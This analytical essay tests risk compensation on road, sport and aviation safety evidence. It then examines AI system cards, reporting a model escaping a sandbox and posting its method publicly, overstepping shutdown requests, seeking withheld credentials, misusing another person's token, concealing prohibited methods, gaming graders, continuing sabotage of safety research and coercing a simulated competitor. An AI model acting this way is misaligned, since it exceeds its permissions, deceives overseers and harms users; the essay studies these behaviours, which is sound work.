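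The 45% figure is the effect of wearing a belt on a person's risk of dying in a crash. The 5% to 9% figure is the effect of a belt law on all occupant deaths, and a law changes the behaviour of only some people. In states without a law, about 30% of people already wore belts, and a primary law raised this to about 52%. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and the new wearers were typical drivers, occupant deaths should have fallen by about 11%. The studies found a fall of 5% to 9%, so the gap is about 2 to 6 percentage points, rather than the 36 to 40 points suggested by a direct comparison with 45%.

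If risk compensation explained all of what remains, the offset would be between a fifth and a little over half. A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that less careful drivers are also less likely to wear belts, so those who obey a new law are probably safer than those who ignore it. If the new wearers had only 60% of the average driver's risk of a fatal crash, the law should have cut deaths by about 7%, well within the range the studies found. Cohen and Einav similarly explain why their estimate of lives saved was less than half of NHTSA's. The agency based its figure on belt use among people in fatal crashes, which differs from belt use in roadside surveys.

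The studies that Maheshri and Winston rate most highly also looked directly for riskier driving, in deaths among people outside cars, and found little consistent sign of it. The critique is therefore a strong argument against estimating net benefits from crash data, but it does little to show a large offset for belts. Police reports are still useful for estimating the direct effect of belts, which Evans put at 42% by comparing belted and unbelted people in the same car in the same crash. Maheshri and Winston object that pairs with such different habits are unusual. This is a fair reason for caution about the exact figure, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the estimated effect.

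Maheshri and Winston also argue from national trends. Belt use in America rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, yet road deaths fell by only about 2%. They concede that this comparison does not control for other influences, but they find it hard to name any that could have hidden a larger benefit. One candidate is the increase in driving. Americans drove nearly a fifth more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by much more than 2%. Another is phones, which became a common distraction over the same period.

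Their standard also casts doubt on their own 2006 finding that drivers offset the benefit of airbags. In the Washington study, they tried to separate the effect of airbags from the kind of person who buys them by using factors that should influence the purchase but not the risk of an accident, such as an insurance discount and previous ownership of a car with airbags. They argue in the 2026 paper that a driver's temperament contaminates nearly every factor of this kind, because cautious people both choose safer cars and drive more carefully. Someone who has owned two cars with airbags is a good example of a cautious person.

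More recent data may narrow the dispute. Maheshri, Winston and Wu compared otherwise identical cars whose different trim levels got driver-assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking, at different times. These features cut accidents of all types by 11% to 14% and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third, after any change in how people drove. Maheshri and Winston contrast this with a simulation in which automatic braking cut pedestrians' risk of death by up to 85%, but this again compares different kinds of accident. Sensors in cars and on roads could eventually record ordinary trips as well as crashes, with and without a given device. Researchers could then observe changes in driving directly, instead of usually inferring them from benefits that failed to appear.

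### Estimates by device

The table gives each device's direct effect and the best available estimate of its offset. The direct-effect figures come mainly from laboratory work and crash records. The figure for bicycle helmets comes from studies comparing injured cyclists with and without helmets, which Olivier and a colleague later pooled.

| Measure | Direct effect | Estimated offset | Confidence |
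|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | 40% to 50% fewer deaths among front-seat occupants in a crash | Probably small. Harm to people outside cars cancels at most about a fifth of the lives saved | Fairly high that most of the gain remains, lower on the exact share |
| Airbags | Forecast of 20% fewer injuries and up to 40% fewer deaths | Anywhere from none to more than 100% | Very low, with 16 serious accidents in the main study |
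| Anti-lock brakes in cars | Steering while braking and usually shorter stops, with no agreed figure for crashes | Large, perhaps close to 100%, among Munich taxi drivers. Unclear among ordinary motorists, who may also misuse the brakes | High that drivers respond, low on how much |
| Anti-lock brakes on motorcycles | Fewer falls under hard braking | Unknown, but 37% fewer fatal crashes remain after any response | Moderate, because careful riders may choose these brakes |
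| Bicycle helmets | About half as many head injuries among cyclists who crash | Close to zero for cyclists' own behaviour. Drivers may pass slightly closer | Moderate |
| Ski helmets | Fewer and milder head injuries | Unknown, since studies disagree about whether wearers take more risks | Low |

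## Whether skill is spent differently from protection

A more capable AI planner is more like a skilled driver than a driver wearing a seat belt, so how people respond to greater skill or better-performing equipment is a closer test of the analogy than how they respond to seat belts and helmets.

### Skid training

Until the end of the 1980s, every new driver in Norway had to take a course in recovering from a skid. According to International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines adverse effects of skid training*, crash data showed that new drivers had more crashes after the course. A short course for Norwegian truck drivers also appeared to raise their crash rate.

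Glad's *Fase 2 i foereropplaeringen* separately measured two courses that new Norwegian drivers took in the second phase of their training, one on driving in the dark and one on slippery surfaces. The dark-driving course lowered their accident risk for a couple of years, while the slippery-surface course raised it. Both effects appeared only among men. So whether extra training helps or harms depends on its content. Perhaps a night drive teaches people how little their headlights show, while a few controlled slides on a practice track make them feel they have mastered ice.

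Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. Researchers sent a questionnaire to 41,000 new drivers, half licensed in the year before the change and half in the year after, and about three quarters replied. The training had made no difference to accidents on slippery roads. International Fleet World reports that a short Finnish course did harm, as in Norway, so the Finnish evidence is mixed, but nobody seems to have found the intended benefit.

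The usual explanation is that confidence grew faster than skill. *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, points out that the right response to a skid is complex and sometimes counterintuitive, and that a short course cannot make it automatic. The students still think they have learned it. The International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017) adds that the skills fade quickly. It recommends teaching new drivers calibration instead, so that they correctly judge what they can handle.

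Suppose a driver can take an icy bend at up to 50 km/h, knows it, and drives at 45. A course raises the real limit to 53 but leaves the driver believing it is 60. The driver keeps the same 5 km/h margin, takes the bend at 55, and slides off the road, despite having gained some skill and wanting no more risk than before. If the skill fades but the belief doesn't, the driver will overestimate the limit by even more.

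Another possible explanation is that Norwegian drivers overestimated the danger of ice before the course and so drove more slowly than they needed to. If the course lowered their fear more than it lowered the danger, they would crash more often even if their new beliefs were accurate. Better-informed drivers would then be accepting more crashes in exchange for a quicker journey, as in Peltzman's theory, whereas under the first explanation the extra crashes are a mistake. Crash records alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

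Ordinary driving practice reduces crash risk much more than a short course does. New drivers in Norway cut their crash risk by about half in their first eight or nine months on the road. Norwegian researchers have hypothesized that risk rises with a moderate amount of training and falls with more, as real skill catches up with perceived skill. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) tested an anti-skid course adapted to four types of young driver, from sensation seekers to safety seekers. They found no significant effect on accidents, but with 169 students they could have detected only a very large one.

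### Race drivers on ordinary roads

In 1974, Williams and O'Neill's *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers* reported that holders of a national competition licence in Florida, New York and Texas had more crashes and traffic violations on public roads than other drivers of the same age and sex. This was true in all three states, and the difference was largest for speeding. Many people in racing had believed that skill made drivers safer on public roads, and in the early 1970s the American road-safety agency considered a "Master Driver's License" that would give privileges to drivers of proven skill.

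The racing drivers also drove more miles, but according to *Driver Behavior*, this did not account for the whole difference. Evans gives two explanations and says that the study cannot show which is right. Racing drivers may use their extra skill to drive more aggressively, or racing may attract people who would take risks anyway. In the second case, they might have crashed even more without their training. A researcher would have to follow the same people from before they took up racing until afterwards to see whether their driving records got worse.

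Evans also compares drivers by age. Young drivers have sharper eyesight and faster reactions, yet 40-year-olds have about a sixth as many severe crashes per mile as 20-year-olds. Experience explains some of this, but he doubts that it explains much, because arrests for crimes unrelated to driving fall with age in a similar way. Like the racing records, this is evidence that people with more ability may crash more, but it doesn't show that the ability is the cause.

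### Motor racing

A little extra speed matters a lot in a race. In a 300-lap race with 30-second laps, a driver who gains a tenth of a second on every lap gains 30 seconds by the end, which can turn a poor finish into a win. A commuter who speeds up by the same proportion on a half-hour drive arrives six seconds earlier.

Two studies have looked for risk compensation in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010) found that after NASCAR made a head and neck restraint compulsory in 2001, accidents became more common while serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared.

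Trammell mentions NASCAR as a field with especially strong evidence for a large response. But if a restraint cuts serious injuries per crash by 90%, a 20% rise in crashes offsets only about 2% of the gain. Racetracks also began installing energy-absorbing walls in 2002, so the restraint probably didn't cause all of the fall in injuries.

The restraint only protects the driver, as seat belts do, and ordinary motorists responded little to seat belts. Racing drivers probably responded differently because the prize gives them a reason to turn any extra safety into speed.

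### Skydiving and Booth's rule

Skydivers often credit Bill Booth, who invented a quick-release system for faulty parachutes, with the rule that as gear gets safer, skydivers take more chances and the fatality rate stays constant. This is Wilde's theory applied to a single sport, and the sport has unusually good records for testing it. The United States Parachute Association (USPA) has counted deaths since 1961, and its *How Safe is Skydiving?* compares them with the estimated number of jumps in each year from 2004 to 2025. The table groups these yearly figures.

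| Years | Deaths | Estimated jumps | Deaths per 100,000 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | 117 | 12.8 million | 0.91 |
| 2009–2013 | 105 | 15.4 million | 0.68 |
| 2014–2018 | 103 | 16.4 million | 0.63 |
| 2019–2023 | 66 | 17.2 million | 0.38 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 7.4 million | 0.34 |

The death rate varies a lot from year to year. It doubled from 0.23 per 100,000 jumps in 2024 to 0.46 in 2025, but deaths only rose from 9 to 16, a change that chance alone could produce. The long-term decline is much clearer. In 1961, according to Parachutist's *A Widespread Improvement* (2024), 11 people died per 100,000 jumps. At that rate, about 380 skydivers would have died in 2025. Booth seems not to believe the rule in its strict form, since he estimates in HuffPost's *With One Invention, Bill Booth Has Made Skydiving A Whole Lot Safer* that the sport has become roughly 20 times safer since he took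 it up.

The rule fits the 1990s better than other periods. Parachutist's *Skydiving Fatalities Hit Historic Low* gives an average of 34.1 deaths a year in the 1980s and 32.3 in the 1990s, a small fall for a decade in which equipment improved a great deal. One improvement was the automatic activation device, which opens the reserve parachute if the jumper is still falling fast at a set height. Napier, Findley and Self (2020) report in *Risk Homeostasis* that one popular model, the Cypres, went from about 110 units in the United States in 1991 to 21,700 in 1998. Over the same years, deaths among jumpers who opened no parachute, or opened it too late, fell from 14 to none, while deaths on landing under an open parachute rose from 3 to 18.

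Napier and colleagues attribute the shift to risk homeostasis, though they acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove it. Their statistical evidence is weak. The correlation between the lives the device saved each year and landing deaths is 0.45 over eight years, and one at least that strong would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Landing deaths also started to rise early, with 10 in 1993, when only about 3,000 units were in use and the device had saved three people in total.

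However, their figures contain a hint that jumpers came to rely on the device. The number who failed to open a parachute in time, counting both those who died and those the device saved, rose from about 11 a year in 1991–93 to 21 a year in 1995–97, then fell to 12 in 1998. More jumps may explain part of the rise, and some of the people saved might have opened a parachute at the last moment anyway. But skydivers also describe this reliance. Brodsky-Chenfeld (2021), in *Safer Than We Used to Be?*, recalls that he lost his instinct for height after one week with an altimeter that sounds an alarm. When the alarm failed to sound, his team was still performing formations at 2,000 feet.

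The parachutes better explain the landing deaths. Under the old round parachutes, Brodsky-Chenfeld writes, the worst that usually happened on landing was a broken leg. Modern canopies fly like wings, and a small one flies very fast. Skydivers describe this by wing loading, the pounds carried by each square foot of canopy. A jumper who weighs 210 pounds with equipment needs a canopy of about 260 square feet to fly at a student's loading of 0.8, but some experts fly at 3, which takes a canopy of only 70 square feet. In the early 1990s no manufacturer sold one that small. Experts turn hard near the ground to build speed, and may dive at more than 80 miles an hour before they level out to skim the surface.

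Skydivers used their better equipment to make these landings, which have no purpose except the thrill and, in competitions, the score. The landings changed the way skydivers die. In 2023, six of the ten people who died in the United States were landing under working parachutes, and four of those six had deliberately begun a fast turn. One of the four had made more than 5,000 jumps. USPA's *A Positive Direction* reports that by 2021 nobody had died from failing to open a parachute for six years, and credits the activation devices and a habit of opening higher. The pattern extends beyond the United States. FAI, the world air sports federation, counted 27 deaths in 2024, 15 of them after the main parachute had opened successfully.

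But the share of deaths that happen on landing can rise even when landings cause no more deaths. Parachutist's *The 2024 Non-Fatal Incident Summary Part One* reports that the number of landing incidents has stayed fairly stable, and that their share has grown because other kinds of accident declined. Deliberate fast turns caused about 16% of American skydiving deaths between 2004 and 2023. If skydivers had given them up and changed nothing else, the death rate would have been about a sixth lower. This offset is real but small compared with the fall in the death rate since 1961.

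Skydivers have also regained some of the lost safety. From 2005, USPA added advanced canopy training, asked skydiving centres to separate fast landings from ordinary ones, and then made canopy training part of a licence. Bell (2019), in *Getting to Zero Isn’t Impossible, We Just Haven’t Done It Yet*, reports that deaths in canopy-related incidents fell from an average of 12.5 a year in 1999–2011 to 7.5 a year afterwards. Bell was USPA's director of safety and training, so he had a stake in the result, and other changes may have helped. But the number of jumps grew over those years, so the risk per jump fell proportionally more than deaths did. Unlike Norway's skid course, this training came with rules about where and how people could use the skill.

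### Airliners

Commercial flying has kept far more of its gains. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and his colleague Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight had fallen from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, flight simulators, and systems that warn pilots of high ground and nearby aircraft all contributed, as did investigating every serious crash and correcting its causes. Airlines did not use these gains to fly much faster than they did in the 1960s, because drag and fuel costs rise steeply near the speed of sound.

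The pilots could not have chosen otherwise either. In *Driver Behavior*, Evans groups them with the bus drivers, who have little say in how difficult their task is.

But the industry has given up part of a safety gain when it had a good reason to. An ordinary altimeter works out height from air pressure, which changes more slowly with height in thin air, so the same pressure error produces a height error about three times as large at 35,000 feet as at sea level. Controllers therefore long kept aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet, and 1,000 feet apart below it. By the 1990s, better altimeters and autopilots let aircraft hold a height much more accurately. Regulators could have kept the old spacing and used the whole improvement to lower the risk of collision. Instead, they halved the spacing to 1,000 feet, over the North Atlantic from 1997, in Europe from 2002 and in the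 United States from 2005. This created six more cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, so more aircraft could fly at the heights where they burn least fuel.

The regulators first set the risk they would accept at five fatal accidents per billion flight hours from the loss of vertical separation, of which errors in height-keeping equipment may cause at most half. An aircraft that flew 4,000 hours a year at this limit would have one such accident in 50,000 years on average. Nobody could check a risk this small by counting collisions, so monitoring agencies measure how accurately aircraft hold their heights and calculate the risk from that. O'Neill and Williams said drivers have no such way to measure their own risk.

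A limit of this kind resembles Wilde's target risk, but nobody has to take all the risk it allows. It also covers risks other than altimeter error. In some regions, agencies have at times estimated a total risk above the limit, mainly because pilots and controllers made mistakes about which height an aircraft should fly at. Accurate instruments can make such a mistake more dangerous. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over the Amazon, killing 154 people. Both were flying at 37,000 feet, precisely following the same airway in opposite directions.

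### How much payoff ceilings explain

Racing and airline flying turned out as Trammell expected. Racing drivers compensated even for a device that only protects them, while airlines, which had long since stopped benefiting from flying faster, kept most of their safety gains. The change in vertical spacing also fits, because airlines still wanted more room at the best altitudes.

Comparing airlines with racing teams can't prove the point, because they differ in other ways. Airline pilots follow fixed procedures, passengers would leave an airline after a few crashes, and regulators watch airlines closely. Any of these might have preserved the safety gains even if recklessness had benefited the airlines.

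Skydiving is more informative, because the same people face several dangers at once. A skydiver who trusts an activation device gains little by opening a parachute lower, so the device could almost eliminate deaths from unopened parachutes. But a faster canopy is more exciting at every size, so the same skydiver has no obvious ceiling when choosing a canopy. Because the ceiling depends on the particular choice rather than the whole activity, we should expect people to keep the safety gain against some dangers and give it up against others. Deaths have shifted from unopened parachutes to fast landings, roughly as this predicts.

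Skid training does not fit the idea that people take little extra risk when they have little to gain from it. A driver saves only a few seconds by taking an icy bend faster, so the training should have made people safer. In Norway it made them less safe, most likely because drivers misjudged what they had learned. A small payoff removes the reason to take more risk on purpose, but drivers who misjudge their skill can still take more risk without meaning to.

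## Whether more capable AI systems act more boldly

After Norway's skid course, researchers could not tell from crash records whether drivers had misjudged their new skill or knowingly used it to drive faster. AI models are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can give an older and a newer model the same task many times and compare what they do. If the newer model takes more drastic measures, it is bolder. If it takes milder ones but still causes more trouble in practice, the cause is something else, such as the tasks people give it or the damage each mistake does.

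The fullest comparison of this kind concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a language model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic thought the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it limited access to selected partners, for use in defensive security work.

### Mythos Preview on the same tasks as its predecessor

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, makes two claims that seem to conflict. It calls Mythos Preview Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour comes closest to what Anthropic intends. It also says the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any Anthropic has released.

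The claim about behaviour is based on tests that put Mythos Preview and earlier models in similar situations. The broadest is an automated audit of about 2,300 sessions per model. In each session, a second AI model sets up a scenario and probes the model under test, and a third scores what it did. Mythos Preview improved on its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on nearly every safety measure, including reckless tool use (consequential actions that go beyond the request and are hard to reverse).

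Another test gives the model a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, with little time left and nobody to ask. The model can fail by acting destructively or by giving up before it has looked for a safe way to finish. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of second-hand notes on the card, reports combined failure rates of 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5. Counting both kinds of failure matters because a model that had become safer only by attempting less would have given up more often, and Mythos Preview did not.

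Anthropic's researchers also collected records of internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had deleted files, stopped other people's jobs or done something similar without permission. They cut each record just before the destructive action and let Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each choose the next step. Mythos Preview chose a destructive step less often, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions the researchers used. The method can also make a new model look safer than it is, because it tests only situations in which some earlier version is known to have gone wrong.

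### The incidents

Despite these results, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents while testing the model and using it internally. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way to reach the open internet and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

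In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that no longer produced useful results. The model shut down every similar evaluation anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Other versions published internal code on a public page against the user's intent, or searched the memory of running programs for passwords and keys that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

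In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions also concealed what they had done. One obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then planned in its written reasoning to keep its final answer from looking too accurate. Anthropic is fairly confident that these versions were trying to finish the assigned task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. It saw no such severe behaviour from the final version, which still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

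Anthropic concludes that reckless actions became rarer but tended to have more dramatic consequences. Its explanations for the incidents are less consistent. In one place it writes that every version it used, including the early ones, seemed to pose less risk than Opus 4.6 on tests that isolate a model's decisions, so it attributes the incidents to greater capability and the new uses this made possible. Elsewhere it attributes them mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to "incrementally worse behavior" in the early versions.

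Both statements can be true if the tests missed something, and Anthropic gives reasons to think they did. Its automated audits struggle to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. A 24-hour safety review before internal release also failed to catch the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model considered that it might be in a test, and it may behave better when it does. The tests are therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was less reckless on short, well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence about long, open-ended ones.

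### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic uses an analogy to mountaineering guides to explain how a more careful model can be more dangerous. A novice guide may be more careless than a seasoned one, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the seasoned guide can take them to more remote and dangerous places. The clients may therefore end up in more danger with the seasoned guide.

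If a new model acts recklessly a quarter as often as the old one, but each reckless act does ten times as much damage, the expected damage is 2.5 times what it was. With the same damage per act, it would have fallen by 75%, so the increase in damage per act offsets 300% of the expected reduction. Total damage can therefore rise even though the model has become less willing to take risks. These figures are invented, since Anthropic measured how often models act recklessly in its tests but not the average damage.

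In Anthropic's comparison, the guide does not become bolder, because the clients choose the harder climb. The comparison therefore describes how people respond to a skilled planner more than how the planner uses its skill.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) reject the comparison in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. They object that it treats the risk as a matter of trust between an expert and a client, as if people had agreed to go on the climb, and that it makes software seem like a person. They prefer to compare the public to passengers on a commercial flight, with AI as the engine and to some extent the aircraft itself.

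Critics rightly point out that many of the people an AI system could harm never chose to use it. This objection concerns who bears the risk and does not affect the reasoning about scope. A large airliner may crash less often than a small aircraft and still kill more people when it does. Air travel is also an awkward comparison for a warning, because airlines kept most of their safety gains. However, they did so under conditions that an AI system working on an open-ended task may lack.

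### Later models

Anthropic's later system cards don't show each more capable model doing worse than the one before, as we would expect if capability by itself made models reckless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports that the model took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than either of the two previous Opus models, although it is more capable than both. Its worst cases in internal use were milder than those of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's staff had also used it less. With less use, the worst case seen would usually be milder even if the two models were equally reckless.

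The next step up in capability brought a small change in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports slightly more reckless tool use than for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. Outside testers also noted that Mythos 5 takes the initiative somewhat more readily than other recent models. In one simulated session, it had to submit a code change, but the usual tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access token, called using it "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and then used it.

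| Model | Capability | Reckless tool use in the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Far above Opus 4.6 | Less than Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Above Opus 4.7, below Mythos Preview | Less than Opus 4.7, with overall behaviour broadly in line with Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Above Mythos Preview | Slightly more than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, far less than Sonnet 4.6 |

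Sonnet 4.6 is less capable than all three models in the table, but it was the most reckless of the models Anthropic compared with Mythos 5. Across these models, recklessness on the same tests does not steadily rise or fall with capability.

Mythos 5 did much worse on a narrower test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute gave each model the record of a session in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine safety research, to see whether it would continue. Mythos 5 actively continued undermining the research 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. None of the models undermined the research when they started from a clean record, so the test measures how readily a model continues a bad course of action. The institute cautions that such records may never occur in real use.

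Anthropic has mostly rated overall risk higher as its models have become more capable. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties in a model that is no more capable overall than the best one already generally available. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment methods are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising. The guide comparison follows the same reasoning, and the risk can rise in this way even if models behave better on any given task.

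### Answering a question or declining it

A model takes a risk when it answers a question instead of saying that it doesn't know. Researchers can study this kind of boldness by giving every model the same questions and counting how often each one answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to guess.

An early example comes from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its model o3. On a set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly and gave false answers to 33%. For the older o1, the figures were 47% and 16%. OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall.

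If both figures are shares of all the questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 only 63%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so it gained accuracy through extra guesses that were wrong more often than right. OpenAI has since replaced o3 several times, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows how a model can score better by being bolder.

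*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers end up with models that guess. Most influential tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by declining, so it scores best by always guessing. The paper argues that some false answers are unavoidable after the first stage of training, and that later training fails to remove them because developers tune models to do well on these tests.

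In Trammell's terms, such a test sets the fallback value at zero, because declining scores no better than failing. The paper proposes raising it by telling the model in advance the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering scores better on average than declining only when the model is more than 75% sure. Answering gains an average of 0.2 points at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%.

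Anthropic now regularly evaluates its models with tests that let them decline to answer without penalty. In April 2026 it used three sets of obscure factual questions, gave the models no web access, and subtracted wrong answers from right ones. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. Mythos Preview had the highest net score of the Claude models on all three sets, which Anthropic takes as a sign of better calibration.

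The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a model can raise its net score just by knowing more. Suppose one model answers 70 questions out of 100, with 40 right and 30 wrong, for a net score of 10. A better-informed model that never declines, and gets 70 right and 30 wrong, scores 40. To separate knowledge from boldness, researchers would need to report how often each model declined and how often it was right at each level of confidence.

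Other results more directly concern how readily models admit that they lack something they need. Anthropic gave its models 500 requests that needed a tool they did not have, such as a database connection, and 500 that referred to missing files or earlier conversations. Mythos Preview invented results least often in both sets. Older models had often fabricated the missing tool's output, but Mythos Preview pointed out that it had no such tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. Anthropic had picked the requests because they tended to mislead Opus 4.6, so the results exaggerate the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

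Opus 4.8, though less capable than Mythos Preview, was about one-fifth as likely to report dishonestly on its own coding work. It also scored ten times lower than Opus 4.7 on a test of overconfidence. Yet people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release complained that it was overconfident and argumentative about facts, so some of the improvement may not reach ordinary conversations. These results suggest that a developer can train a model to be more cautious in its claims even as it becomes more capable. A more capable model need not give more false answers if its developer rewards it for declining to answer.

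### Why a more capable model might do more harm

A new AI model may cause more harm than its predecessor for at least three reasons. It may have rationally attempted bolder actions because its greater capability made them more likely to succeed, as Trammell's model predicts. Its training may have rewarded it for completing tasks by any means. Or it may have had more opportunity to do harm. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

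| Explanation | A more capable model on the same task | The same capability under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational response to capability | Bolder where the bolder action has become more likely to succeed | Bolder if failure costs less |
| Training that rewards completion at any cost | Bolder or more careful, depending on how it was trained | Less reckless after better training |
| Wider opportunity to do harm | No more reckless | More incidents as use and access grow |

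The Mythos Preview case fits the opportunity explanation well. The model did better than its predecessor on nearly every fixed task, but staff used it more widely and with less supervision, and it was skilled enough to do things a weaker model could not.

The comparison between early and final versions of Mythos Preview suggests that training affects this behaviour. Anthropic adjusted the training several times with the incidents in mind, and the severe ones stopped appearing. Versions of one model probably differ less in capability than successive models do, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of training. It doesn't prove that training caused the behaviour, because training can also suppress a tendency that came from somewhere else.

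There is more direct evidence that training did reward shortcuts. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on Mythos Preview, says Anthropic screens training tasks beforehand for ways to earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic found and fixed many, but missed some. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got round network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the intended work, using the same technique as in the escape from the sealed-off computer.

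Opus 4.8 showed a related habit of reasoning about how to satisfy whatever was grading its work, in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. This happened in about 0.1% of training episodes. In one internal session, a checking program read only the last 400 kilobytes of the record and kept the model from stopping while that portion showed signs of failing tests. The model planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the portion being checked. Anthropic did not find that this habit led to more unwanted behaviour overall, but it regards the trend as worrying.

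There is less clear evidence that AI systems act boldly as a rational response to their greater capability. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes retried a failed action hundreds of times despite mounting evidence that it could not succeed. In internal use, its attempts to get round restrictions were never subtle and often failed. A planner that chose bold actions because they had become more likely to succeed would have dropped many of these attempts. But if training doesn't penalize failure, the planner loses nothing by making even a hopeless attempt, so training incentives and a rational response to capability can overlap as explanations. Training determines how much success and failure matter to the planner, and capability then affects which action is best.

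The best sign of a rational response comes from a simulated business competition run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Each model managed vending machines and was told that only the most profitable agents would be allowed to continue after a year. An early version of Mythos Preview did two things that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did not. It turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate its prices, and it knowingly kept a delivery it had not been billed for.

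Under those rules a modest profit was worth little more than a loss, so Trammell's model predicts that any agent able to succeed at bold play will choose it. But a weaker AI model may never have gained a dependent customer to threaten. If so, it differed in its options rather than its willingness to use them. Anthropic also regrets that Andon Labs could not test the final version.

Even a planner that responds to its chances of success can misjudge them, as a test on the Firefox web browser shows. Anthropic gave its models a collection of crashes and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Mythos Preview nearly always chose the same two flaws, the easiest to exploit, and succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed those two flaws. From reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had also recognised them as the most promising but lacked the skill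 to exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly and found some it could use.

Testing one model under different conditions could separate a rational response from a trained habit more cleanly than comparing models, which differ in both capability and training. Researchers could change only the model's tools, so that a forbidden shortcut works 10% of the time in some runs and 90% in others, and then vary the stated penalty for using it. If the model attempts the shortcut more often when it is likely to work, and less often when the penalty is high, it is weighing the chance of success against the penalty. If it attempts the shortcut equally often in every condition, the behavior more likely comes from its training, and better tools alone would not make it bolder.

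## Whether the people who deploy AI take back the gain

Like the clients in Anthropic's comparison with mountaineering guides, deployers can offset some of the reliability gained from a better model by giving it harder tasks, watching it less closely or handing over more work.

### Longer and harder tasks

METR's time horizons are the lengths of task a model completes at given success rates. On METR's original software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers. Its 80% horizon was about 27 minutes. A deployer could therefore give the same model half-hour tasks and have about one in five fail, or five-hour tasks and have about half fail.

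Suppose a firm had been giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59-minute tasks, its 50% horizon, and then replaced it with Opus 4.5. The table gives an estimate of the new failure rate, based on the kind of success curve METR uses, drawn through Opus 4.5's two horizons.

| Tasks the firm gives Opus 4.5 | Failure rate | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 59 minutes, as before | 28% | 0% |
| 2 hours | 37% | 42% |
| 4 hours 50 minutes | 50% | 100% |
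| 8 hours | 57% | 134% |

The model is the same in every row, so only the firm's choice of task changes the failure rate. The firm has a reason to choose longer tasks, because an attempt at a 59-minute task produces, on average, 42 minutes' worth of finished human work, while an attempt at one of 4 hours and 50 minutes produces 145 minutes' worth. The longer tasks are the better choice as long as the failures do little damage and someone notices them.

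The horizons are uncertain. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the upper end of the plausible range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest take.

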